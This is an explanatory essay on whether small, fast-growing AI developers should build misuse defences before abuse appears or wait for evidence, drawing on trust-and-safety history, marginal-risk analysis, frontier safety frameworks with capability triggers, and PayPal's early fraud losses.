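# Should small, fast-growing AI developers build misuse defences before harm appears or wait for evidence?

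## What a small AI developer has to decide

AI developers have to decide how much to spend on preventing misuse and when to spend it. For a small company, the timing is harder to decide. A company with a few dozen engineers, a product that gains users every week and no record of abuse can move engineers off the product now to build defences against misuse nobody has yet reported, or it can keep building the product and deal with abuse when it appears.

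Misuse means deliberately using a product to harm others, for example by running a fraud, making a sexual deepfake of a classmate or breaking into a hospital's network. Harm caused by a model's errors is a separate problem. A misuse defence is anything a company does to prevent, detect or stop misuse, from changing the training data to providing an email address for complaints.

A defence is reactive if the company builds it after seeing that kind of abuse on its own product, and proactive if the company builds it before. A voice-cloning firm that adds a filter after its product is used in a scam has acted reactively, even though the filter may stop the next scam before it reaches anyone. A proactive defence can still be based on evidence, as when an image company blocks deepfakes from its first day because its rivals have had trouble with them. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn write in *Fighting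 the Forever War*, a draft textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, that new companies often run into problems that others first dealt with decades ago.

Most companies build some defences before harm appears and wait for evidence before building others. For example, a company may launch with a model that refuses to explain bomb-making but have no plan for romance scams until a victim contacts it. A small developer therefore has to decide which defences to build first and when to add the others. It can settle part of the timing in advance by choosing a trigger, which is an event or measurement at which it must add a stated defence, such as reaching its hundred-thousandth user or confirming its first fraud.

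The value of a defence also depends on marginal risk, the harm a product adds beyond what people could do without it. A chatbot that drafts an insulting letter adds almost no harm, while a tool that copies a stranger's voice from a short recording adds more because few people could do that before.

### What the company can still see and change

A developer can supply a model in two main ways, and the choice between them decides how much it can do about abuse later.

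An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A developer that offers its model through an API runs the model on its own or rented servers, so every request passes through machines it controls. It can log requests and answers, unless it has promised customers not to keep records. It can also block an answer, replace the model overnight or close an account. But many customers are businesses that build their own products on the model, so the developer may know the business well and know nothing about the person typing.

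A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because many developers who call a release open publish the weights but withhold the training data or part of the code.

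Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot see the requests people send to their own copies. It may know how many downloads the model has had, and it can read the news and look through the modified versions that users upload to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It can publish a better version, but it cannot alter or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choice to add or remove behaviour. Özcan and colleagues describe this as a cheap and easy way around built-in safeguards, and cite research in which well-meaning users weakened the safeguards by accident. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. They give the example of Meta, whose licence ruled out military use of its open-weight models. Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

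The two routes therefore differ in signal lag, the time between the start of abuse and the company learning of it. An API provider can shorten the lag by examining its own logs more closely, but an open-weight developer depends on outsiders to report abuse, and some abuse is never reported.

Many companies, such as the Chinese developer Z.ai, both publish weights and sell access to their models, and the balance can shift fast. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), models installed on customers' own premises brought in 84.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, 86.5% came from its API platform. Most of its paid business had moved to servers where Z.ai can monitor use. It still couldn't monitor how people used its published weights on their own machines.

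### The defences, in the order a company can apply them

1. Data filtering: the developer removes harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns from it.
2. Refusal training: the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests.
3. Testing before release: staff or outside specialists try to get harmful output from the finished model and measure how much help it would give an attacker.
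4. Staged release: the company opens access to the model step by step, with a check before each step.
5. Sign-up checks: the company asks new customers for something that ties them to a real person or business, such as a payment card or an identity document.
6. Classifiers: a smaller model screens requests or outputs for forbidden content.
7. Usage monitoring: the company searches its records for patterns that no single request gives away, such as one customer writing to hundreds of strangers under different names.
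8. Bans: the company closes the accounts of people who abuse the product and tries to keep them from coming back.
9. Takedown and reporting: the company removes harmful material that it hosts, gives victims a way to complain, and passes serious cases to the police or to child-protection bodies.

Data filtering, refusal training and testing happen before release, so every developer can use them. Sign-up checks, usage monitoring and bans work only while requests pass through the developer's servers. The same is mostly true of classifiers. An open-weight developer can publish a classifier with its model, but anyone who downloads both can run the model alone. Takedown is weaker for open-weight models, where the developer can ask a hosting site to delete a version that somebody has modified for abuse.

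For an open-weight developer, staged release usually means offering a hosted service first and releasing the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, followed that order with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It released the weights on 27 July, after the model's debut had set off a sell-off in technology shares, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). A delay like this counts as staged release only if the company runs checks during it and would withhold the weights if the results were bad.

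Z.ai reports several of these defences to its investors. Before it publishes a model, it runs red-team tests (staged attacks on its own system) with outside security teams and uses new samples from those tests to strengthen its review system. It also limits its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities to verified researchers and institutions. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own platform, but it cannot check who is using a downloaded copy, where the only remaining protection is whatever the company trained into the weights.

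### Where trust and safety came from

Trust and safety is the work of protecting a service's users and others from abuse of the service, and also the name of the team that does it. Stamos and colleagues define it as preventing the technically correct use of a product in a way that causes harm, and they distinguish it from information security. A hacker who tricks a database into handing over private records makes a system do something its engineers never intended, whereas a messaging app works as intended when someone uses it to send a threat. Most misuse of AI models is of the second kind. For example, a model that drafts a fake invoice for a fraudster is doing what it does for any accountant. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals, looks more like hacking, so an AI developer needs some skill in both trust and safety and information security.

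People were policing online conduct before companies hired teams to do it. Tech Policy Press' *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future of Digital Trust* starts its history with the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the pre-commercial internet, where researchers and hobbyists settled questions of conduct among themselves. Website owners deleted comments and blocked trolls by hand. Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*.

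The auction site eBay was an early exception. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, traces the phrase "trust and safety" to a 1999 press release for eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The program consisted of customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the deal is done. In 2002 eBay hired a former federal prosecutor to run a team called "Rules, Trust and Safety", which aimed to spot fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant users' trust in each other and in eBay, and "safety" meant keeping them safe.

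According to TSPA, early companies did build some defences ahead of time, but mainly against abuse that spoiled the service for everybody, such as the bulk creation of accounts for sending spam. Harassment, hate speech and extremist material got much less attention. This made commercial sense, since spam could drive away many customers while harassing one user put only one customer at risk, but it meant that companies put off dealing with the abuse that did the worst damage to individuals. Teams grew when social media sites such as Myspace, Facebook and YouTube filled up with public posts and had to moderate them to stay in business. Press and political scrutiny pushed the companies further. Some teams grew out of legal departments that had to comply with new laws, and TSPA stresses that no single path fits every company.

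A small AI developer can apply many of the lessons of this history, but not all of them. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety*, calls generative AI tools "creation surfaces" because they produce the harmful material themselves, whereas a social network only carries it. Some standard methods therefore don't work. For example, platforms find known images of child abuse by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

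The other obstacle is the developer's small size. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, lists twelve kinds of team that share trust and safety work at a large company, including content policy, legal, engineering, police liaison and threat research. A firm with forty engineers cannot staff twelve teams, and at best has one or two people who do a bit of everything. Stamos also says many executives in the industry see trust and safety as a cost centre and a drag on the product.

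### Small developers in 2026

A small developer is an AI company with few staff and little revenue compared with the number of people its models reach. Some of these companies are still worth billions. Those that publish figures tend to have already grown, so the available figures mostly describe firms with more than a few dozen engineers.

Moonshot had about 300 people early in 2026, according to Cheng's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. Sacra's investor research page, *Moonshot AI*, estimates that the company's Kimi assistant had roughly 9 million monthly users at the end of 2025, or some 30,000 per employee. Kimi once had more than 20 million, but lost over half of them while its rival DeepSeek was gaining. A company that sizes its defences for its peak number of users may therefore end up paying for more than it needs. But growth can be just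 as abrupt. When Moonshot released its K2.5 model in January 2026, its paying users worldwide quadrupled within days, by the company's own account, which is too little time to hire and train a safety team.

The gap looks even wider at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. It had 568 full-time employees on 30 June 2026 and sold its products in more than 230 countries and regions, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had served over 236 million users and 214,000 business customers, according to Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The 236 million looks like a cumulative total, so dividing it by the headcount would overstate the number of current users per employee. But even if only one in twenty were active, there would be about 20,000 active users per employee. MiniMax spent US$297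 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, against revenue of US$117 million. Like Moonshot and Z.ai, it sells API access and also publishes weights, most recently those of a video model.

Z.ai's platform had over 7.4 million business and developer users by late August 2026, up 144% since January. About 1.6 million of them joined after the end of June. Before officially releasing one of its August models, the company offered it on two outside platforms under a code name. In six days, people ran more than 62 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through it. A trial of that size exposes a model to anyone who wants to abuse it, even before its official release.

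In Europe, ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and has served the public since January 2023. Its recruiting material, reposted as refresh.cv's *AI Safety Policy & Operations*, lists "millions of users and thousands of businesses" and a valuation of US$11 billion. TrueUp, a jobs site, puts its staff at about 600. ElevenLabs has a safety team and is adding to it. In its own version of the advertisement, also titled *AI Safety Policy & Operations*, ElevenLabs wants someone who knows "when to move fast, when to pause".

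Other firms of this kind disclose less. The German company Black Forest Labs makes the Flux image models, which Stamos lists with ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples of generative AI that trust and safety staff now have to think about. When Özcan and colleagues compared AI companies' safety practices in July 2025, Mistral, the French developer best known for its open-weight models, had published a framework for moderating user inputs but no further testing of its models' capabilities. By then it had reportedly also committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code acknowledges that open-weight developers will struggle to monitor misuse after release, and encourages safeguards they can put in place beforehand.

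## Three answers and the reasons for them

A small developer can wait for evidence of abuse, build its defences before launch, or launch with a few cheap defences and add more when it reaches triggers set in advance. Few people hold either of the first two views strictly. Founders who prefer to wait still delete abusive posts when they see them, and safety specialists who prefer to build early still advise new companies not to write too many rules. Most of what both groups have written is about websites that host users' posts, so some of it needs adapting for companies that supply models.

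### Wait for evidence

Founders of very small companies make the clearest case for waiting. Engine, an advocacy group for US startups, surveyed some of them for *Startups, Content Moderation, & Section 230* (2021). Engine was defending Section 230, the law that protects US websites from liability for what their users post, but the founders' reasons apply to any young company whose product people can abuse. The argument below combines those reasons with two further points, about rules and about marginal risk.

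1. A small company has little money and few engineers, and it may fail if it spends them on anything but its product.
2. While the company is small, abuse is rare enough for its staff to handle case by case.
3. Nobody can predict which kinds of abuse a new product will attract, so a company that builds early will often build the wrong thing.
4. Rules are hard to withdraw, so an early mistake lasts.
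5. Many products add little to what abusers can already do.

Therefore a small company should build a defence only after it has seen abuse of that kind on its own product.

Engine's survey supports the points about money and scale. The startups had fewer than ten employees and between 1,000 and 5,000 monthly users. Most did not yet see enough problem content to need a large moderation team or expensive software. Staff reviewed cases as they came up, and nobody did this full time. Most planned to use more technology once they had grown. One founder said that a legal duty to filter content "would put us out of business". Buying software doesn't remove the need for people, either. Tummarello (2024), testifying to Congress for Engine, said the startups in its network that host user content all still needed human review.

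Engine lobbies for startups and does not say how many companies answered its survey, so the survey is weak evidence about startups in general and even weaker evidence about AI developers. A startup with five employees and 5,000 monthly users has 1,000 users per employee, while Moonshot had roughly 30,000 per employee at the end of 2025. The founders in the survey could read complaints one by one because they received few, but an AI developer can be just as short of staff and have thousands of times as many users.

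Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, who mostly argue for building early, also support the point about rules. *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* describes their work at the video-call company Zoom. A professor advised them that moderation is "a one-way ratchet", so a company should start with light rules and add to them. They found that platforms' rules almost always grow longer and more specific. They also warn that a new team can't foresee every problem, so its first rules should leave room for judgement.

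People who want to build first accept that money is short. They deny that abuse is unpredictable.

### How far marginal risk justifies waiting

A careful theory supports the claim that many products add little to what abusers can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. Their assessment has six steps, which they apply to two kinds of misuse.

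| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures |
| Measure the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw where defenders must close them all | Abusers have long used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images by 2020 |
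| List existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Takedowns by the platforms where the images spread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, some from models fine-tuned on one person, and several documented incidents |
| Ask how easily new defences could cope | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone, though sites can remove versions made for this purpose |
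| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk, in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The cybersecurity verdict is less reliable than it was. It rested partly on the lack of known cases, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that their analysis assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders as models improved. Models have since become far better at cybersecurity work. In 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model until it had finished its safety evaluations, citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities serve defenders and attackers. The verdict on sexual images has held up better, and it gives image companies little reason to wait, because they can't argue that their products add little to a harm that open image models have already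 made much easier to commit.

Founders can also misread what the theory shows. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those studies, taken alone, did not demonstrate an increase in risk, which is different from showing that the increase is small. A company that has never compared its voice-cloning tool with what fraudsters could do before does not know whether the tool's marginal risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their method covers only known kinds of misuse and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle by itself whether to release a model.

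The idea has become widely accepted since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, describes broad agreement that marginal risk is the right way to judge the dangers of openness. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives a model's effect relative to existing technology more weight for an open-weight release than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. The paper compares OpenAI's model with open-weight rivals, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and with closed models.

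The risks of open-weight models are still poorly measured. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk these models will add compared with closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that most evaluations still do not systematically test models against existing alternatives.

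Tse and colleagues also point out that judging each release separately can miss small increases in risk that compound. If ten successive releases each raise the number of successful frauds by 5% over the previous level, the total rises by 63%, even though every company can truthfully call its own contribution small. They therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as the latest increase.

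They still recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, and reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. A small developer with a modest language model can reasonably use this to justify delaying expensive tests for help with biological weapons, but not to justify delaying work on sexual deepfakes, because abusers can make those with image models far below the frontier.

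### Build first

Ben Balter joined the community and safety team at GitHub, the code-sharing site, in 2016. While discussing a possible safety feature with an engineer, he worked out that it would help between a handful and a few hundred people on a site with 30 million developers. He dismissed the problem as an "edge case", a view that was soon corrected. Balter (2020) explains in *Trust and safety is not a product edge case* that the number of people affected is a sensible way to rank ordinary bugs but a bad way to rank abuse. A single case of stalking, or of publishing someone's home address so that strangers can harass them, can put a person in physical danger.

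Balter compares this with how companies treat security. A competent company would try to fix a known hole in its software before anyone used it, and would drop other work to fix it after the first attack. It would not leave the hole open because attackers had used it only a few times. Balter asks why companies should protect users' data more carefully than they protect the users.

The full argument for building first adds three claims to Balter's point about severity.

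1. Somebody will start to abuse any new product soon after launch.
2. People who know the field can foresee most of the ways while the product is still being designed.
3. A single case can do severe and lasting harm, and the victim pays for the company's delay.
4. A product designed without defences is hard to repair.

Therefore a company should build defences against foreseeable abuse before it launches.

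Maxim and colleagues illustrate the claims about prediction and repair with an imaginary shop that decides to let customers review its products. Trolls fill the page with hateful reviews as soon as the feature launches. The shop can't tell whether a reviewer bought anything, remove a review or block someone who posts dozens. It has no written rules, so it can't make consistent decisions. A safety specialist at the first design meeting would have spotted most of these problems. The example matches what Maxim and colleagues say they have heard from others in the field. Zoom itself had to stop adding features for 90 days in 2020 to work on privacy, safety and security. Child-safety groups call the practice of planning for abuse at the design stage "safety by design".

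Repair can be harder for a model developer than for a shop. Engineers can add a "report" button to a website at any time, but filtering training data works only before training, so a company that skips it has to train again or rely on other defences. Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable protections for open-weight models, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned.

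People who prefer to wait deny the claim about prediction, and Maxim and colleagues offer support to both sides. They say that safety staff can spot most avenues for abuse in a planned feature, but also that nobody can anticipate all the novel issues a company will face, and they describe the mass disruption of online meetings in 2020 as a new phenomenon. Both statements can be true. A company can foresee abuse that similar products have already suffered, such as the fake reviews, spam and harassment that had troubled other websites for years before the imaginary shop opened. It will often miss abuse that becomes possible only when a new group of users arrives.

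A different weakness of Balter's argument is that it sets no limit on what a company should build. If one possible victim justifies a feature, then every imaginable abuse justifies one, and a firm with forty engineers can't build all those features. Balter and the Zoom team also earned their living from trust and safety, so they had as much reason to stress its value as Engine had to stress its cost.

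### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international panel of scientists that calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

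*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a varied group that leans towards waiting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked for rules based on science and fact. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the marginal-risk paper, and sixteen colleagues argued that governments should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy.

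Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, so anyone who waits for it will systematically neglect some problems. They give several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
- Researchers study what they can measure. They find it fairly easy to detect a model that insults a minority, and much harder to trace subtle bias in its word choices.
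- A system can work well until the day it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect warnings.
- The people who research AI are richer and less varied than the people it affects, and many of them work for the companies that regulation would restrain.

They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

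Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, and process rules limit how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because duties to assess risks, monitor use and report incidents produce the missing evidence.

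Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that such duties are a burden. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, but this does little to reassure a company with forty engineers. The second is that process rules will lead to heavier regulation later. They respond that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since Bommasani's group also calls for monitoring and incident reporting, though it gives regulators no particular role in them.

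The distinction applies to companies too. Banning romantic role-play or refusing customers from some industry is a substantive decision that a company might regret, while keeping records and reading complaints is a process for finding out which bans it needs. Casper and colleagues show why a company might prefer not to know. They quote common legal advice that staff should not write down dangers they notice in a product, because an opposing lawyer may one day read the email. A founder who says there is no evidence of abuse should therefore be able to say what the company has done to look for it. Özcan and colleagues likewise warn against treating the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety.

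### Build a small base and set triggers

Waiting is easier to defend if the company pays for ways to detect abuse, and a company that builds first can make this easier to afford by starting with the cheapest and most widely useful defences. The third answer combines detection with those initial defences.

1. A few cheap defences help against almost every kind of abuse and show the company what kinds it faces.
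2. Expensive defences are worth their price only once a company has reached a certain size, or its models a certain ability.
3. The company can name in advance a measurable sign that it has reached that point.
4. The sign will appear in time, and the company will then do what it promised.

Therefore a company should launch with a small base, open access in stages and fix triggers for the rest.

*Seven trust and safety features to build into your product* (Balter, 2020) lists what such a base might contain: blocking other users, reporting abuse, hiding content, stopping an account from posting, community guidelines, records that let staff reconstruct an incident, and asking users' consent before anyone can interact with them. Balter had social platforms in mind, and a model developer has no use for some of these, since an API customer has nobody to block. But an API provider can adopt four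 of them almost unchanged by publishing rules of use, giving people a way to report harm, keeping records for as long as its privacy promises allow, and having someone available to close accounts at any hour. Of these four, an open-weight developer can only publish rules and take reports.

The Zoom team also recommends starting with light rules, based on broad principles and phrases such as "including" and "as appropriate" that leave room for new cases. But they warn that too much soft language makes decisions seem arbitrary to both staff and users.

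Staged release applies the same method to access. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the remaining risk is acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in steps, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Z.ai similarly released GLM-5.3 in steps, first letting vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opening access more widely and offering an API, and publishing the weights last. Z.ai helped to write the framework that describes this release, so the account is not independent.

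Özcan and colleagues want a similar ladder for the whole industry, with developers opening a model only as far as they have shown it is safe. They acknowledge that a ladder works badly when companies climb it separately. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored better on general benchmarks. Whether restraint by one company is useless, as some people conclude, depends on how many abusers would switch to another model.

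Critics of the third answer mainly dispute that the sign will appear in time and that the company will then act. People who want to build first expect the sign to appear only after people have been harmed. They also doubt that a company under commercial pressure will keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

### What makes a trigger usable

Large developers already use triggers, mostly for extreme dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for advanced models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

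Magic, a startup that builds AI for writing software, has a usable trigger in its policy. The trigger is a score above 50% at the end of a training run on LiveCodeBench, a standard set of programming problems. If a model passes that score, Magic must add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with planned safeguards, to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. The engineers who run the benchmark must tell the company's leaders and board at once. An outsider who knew the score could tell whether the trigger had been met and whether Magic had followed its policy.

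Amazon's policy is too vague to bind the company in the same way. Amazon describes the dangerous capabilities it watches for, and promises that if evaluations show a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". But almost any response could fit that promise, and no outsider could show that Amazon had broken it.

A numerical limit alone doesn't solve the problem. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Elon Musk's company xAI set itself a limit in its policy of answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the same policy, xAI reserves the right to decide that the benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified, so it can release a model that misses the target.

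METR has also written a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It comes closest to what a small company needs. The cheap part takes effect immediately: the company runs its models through public benchmarks for general ability and for skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The expensive part, with deeper testing and stronger safeguards, takes effect when any of three conditions fails:

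- The model scores below a fixed limit on the general benchmarks.
- It scores below a fixed limit on the benchmarks for dangerous skills.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in. It requires a named team to run the tests, publish the scores with each release and tell the chief executive when a limit is exceeded.

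Benchmark triggers need updating as models improve. METR's template lists a score of 48.8% on LiveCodeBench for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, so Magic's limit of 50% was close to the best performance at the time. Models have since improved so much that a new coding company would probably exceed that limit with its first serious product. Tse and colleagues suggest a trigger that doesn't become outdated in this way. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training method, the model's design, the tools it can use or the way they release it.

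Most of these triggers would give a small developer no information about fraud or deepfakes, because they measure what a model can do and not what people do with it, so the company has to write its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, lists user access among the quantities that can define a trigger for a new evaluation. A company could apply that idea to its defences by deciding, for instance, to open no new accounts after its hundred-thousandth user until it has a classifier for sexual images of real people. It could also promise to require a payment card at sign-up within a week of confirming its third fraud. Each promise sets a number, a defence and a limit on delay. The fraud trigger produces a reactive defence, because somebody must lose money before it fires, while the trigger based on user numbers can fire before anyone has been hurt.

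Keeping the promise is the harder problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version, explaining that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of experience (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the most important change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. He also credits the policy with leading Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards somewhat and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

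If a company as prominent as Anthropic can rewrite its triggers, so can a startup with a few months' cash. METR's template still lets a company abandon a trigger, but makes it harder to do so without customers and critics noticing. A committee must approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company must publish the new text with a list of changes and links to earlier versions.

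### Where the answers part

The three answers rest on different beliefs about six points.

| Point | Waiting makes sense if | Building first makes sense if |
|---|---|---|
| How early abuse shows | Staff notice it while it has affected few people | Victims suffer for months before the company hears of it |
| What a late start costs | The company can repair the product and make up the losses | The harm is permanent, or repair halts all other work |
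| What an early start costs | Defences use up money that the company needs to survive | A few cheap defences deal with most foreseeable abuse |
| Whether abuse moves elsewhere | Abusers switch to another product and do as much harm there | Many give up, or find the alternatives slower and worse |
| Whether a mistake can be corrected | The company can change the model or close accounts after launch | Copies are already on other people's machines |
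| Who pays | The company bears the losses and so has reason to act in time | Victims bear the losses and the company can ignore them |

A company that sets triggers is relying mainly on seeing early signs of harm and being able to correct its mistakes. If it learns of a fraud within days and can close the account, it loses little by waiting for a trigger to fire. If it has published the weights, a trigger that fires after release can change only its next model. The company will also find its triggers easier to abandon when outsiders bear the losses.

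## How early a company can know about abuse

A company that waits for evidence, or for a trigger to fire, needs to hear about abuse soon after it starts. This is different from being able to predict abuse before launch. A shopkeeper can be certain that some customers will steal and still not know how much they took until the annual stocktake. If nobody has reported abuse of a new product, that doesn't show that abuse is unlikely or that it hasn't begun. The founders of PayPal wrongly drew both conclusions.

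### PayPal's first six months

PayPal launched its service for sending money by email in October 1999. Max Levchin, a co-founder who ran its technology, described what followed in a Stanford talk, transcribed in eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004). Somebody warned him and fellow co-founder Peter Thiel that they would be overwhelmed by charge-backs. They had never heard of a charge-back, so they decided not to worry about it. Six months later they still hadn't had one, and they concluded that people were "fundamentally good".

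A charge-back is the reversal of a card payment. It arrives late because several people have to act before the company hears anything. Suppose a thief pays with a stolen card number in early January. The cardholder gets a statement in February, perhaps doesn't look at it closely until March, and then complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank investigates and takes the money back from the company. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and in some cases 540, according to *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from the payment processor Adyen. PayPal (2002) told investors in its stock-market prospectus that it typically booked a loss within 90 days of the payment. The first charge-back can take longer, since thieves have to discover a new service before they can use stolen cards on it. Levchin put the usual wait at about six and a half months.

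PayPal's 24 employees began by sending money to their friends. According to its first annual report, the company had 10,000 users in December 1999, 100,000 by early February 2000 and a million by mid-April. If the founders had waited for the first charge-back before building defences against fraud, they would already have had about a million users when they started.

The company's accounts show the same delay.

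| Period | Payments | Provision for losses | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2000 | $46 million | $13,000 | 0.03% |
| April–June 2000 | $249 million | $2.6 million | 1.04% |
| July–September 2000 | $423 million | $5.1 million | 1.21% |
| October–December 2000 | $544 million | $3.3 million | 0.61% |
| 2001 | $3.5 billion | $14.8 million | 0.42% |

The provision is PayPal's estimate of its losses from fraud and disputes, including those it hasn't heard about yet. PayPal based the estimate on past charge-backs, and early in 2000 it had almost no history of them. Some of the provision's jump in the spring is therefore probably from fraud that had begun earlier. Some is from new fraud, as Salon's *Losing faith in PayPal* reports that criminals using computers in Indonesia, Russia and Nigeria attacked the service throughout the spring.

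PayPal's fraud losses in 2000 are less certain than the usual story suggests. Levchin told his Stanford audience that fraud was costing "something like 12 million a month" in June 2000. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *PayPal*, the author Jimmy Soni gives a figure of over $10 million. Neither fits the accounts, which show a provision of $11.0 million for the whole year. PayPal handled about $83 million of payments a month that spring, so $12 million would have been about 14% of that, but Levchin put the highest fraud rate only at "well above 1%". He may have been remembering the company's total spending, which was nearly $12 million a month excluding non-cash costs. The smaller figure was still alarming, since the provision for April to June exceeded the company's revenue for those months.

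The dates in the transcript are also muddled. Levchin gives two fraud rates for the end of 2001, 0.55% and 0.37%, and a rate of 0.49% for the middle of that year. The accounts suggest that the 0.55% figure belongs to the end of 2000.

### What PayPal could have seen sooner

Charge-backs took longer to reach PayPal than any other evidence of fraud. Thieves typed stolen card numbers into new accounts, charged $200 or $300 to each, moved the money through other accounts and withdrew it. They wrote programs to open accounts in bulk. One thief began emailing Levchin about his successes, and claimed to have created 20,000 accounts in one day.

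Each of those accounts left a record on PayPal's own servers when it opened. Levchin and an engineer, David Gausebeck, eventually built a test that made each new customer retype distorted letters, which people could read and the programs of the time could not. The number of new accounts immediately fell by half. Levchin says the company already knew that about half of new accounts were fraudulent. A company that counted sign-ups per hour could have noticed the programs within days, long before the first cardholder complained.

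Signal lag therefore depends partly on which evidence a company chooses to watch. The card networks sent PayPal its charge-backs automatically, and PayPal could not overlook them for long because it had to cover the losses. It could learn from its sign-up records only if someone at the company examined them.

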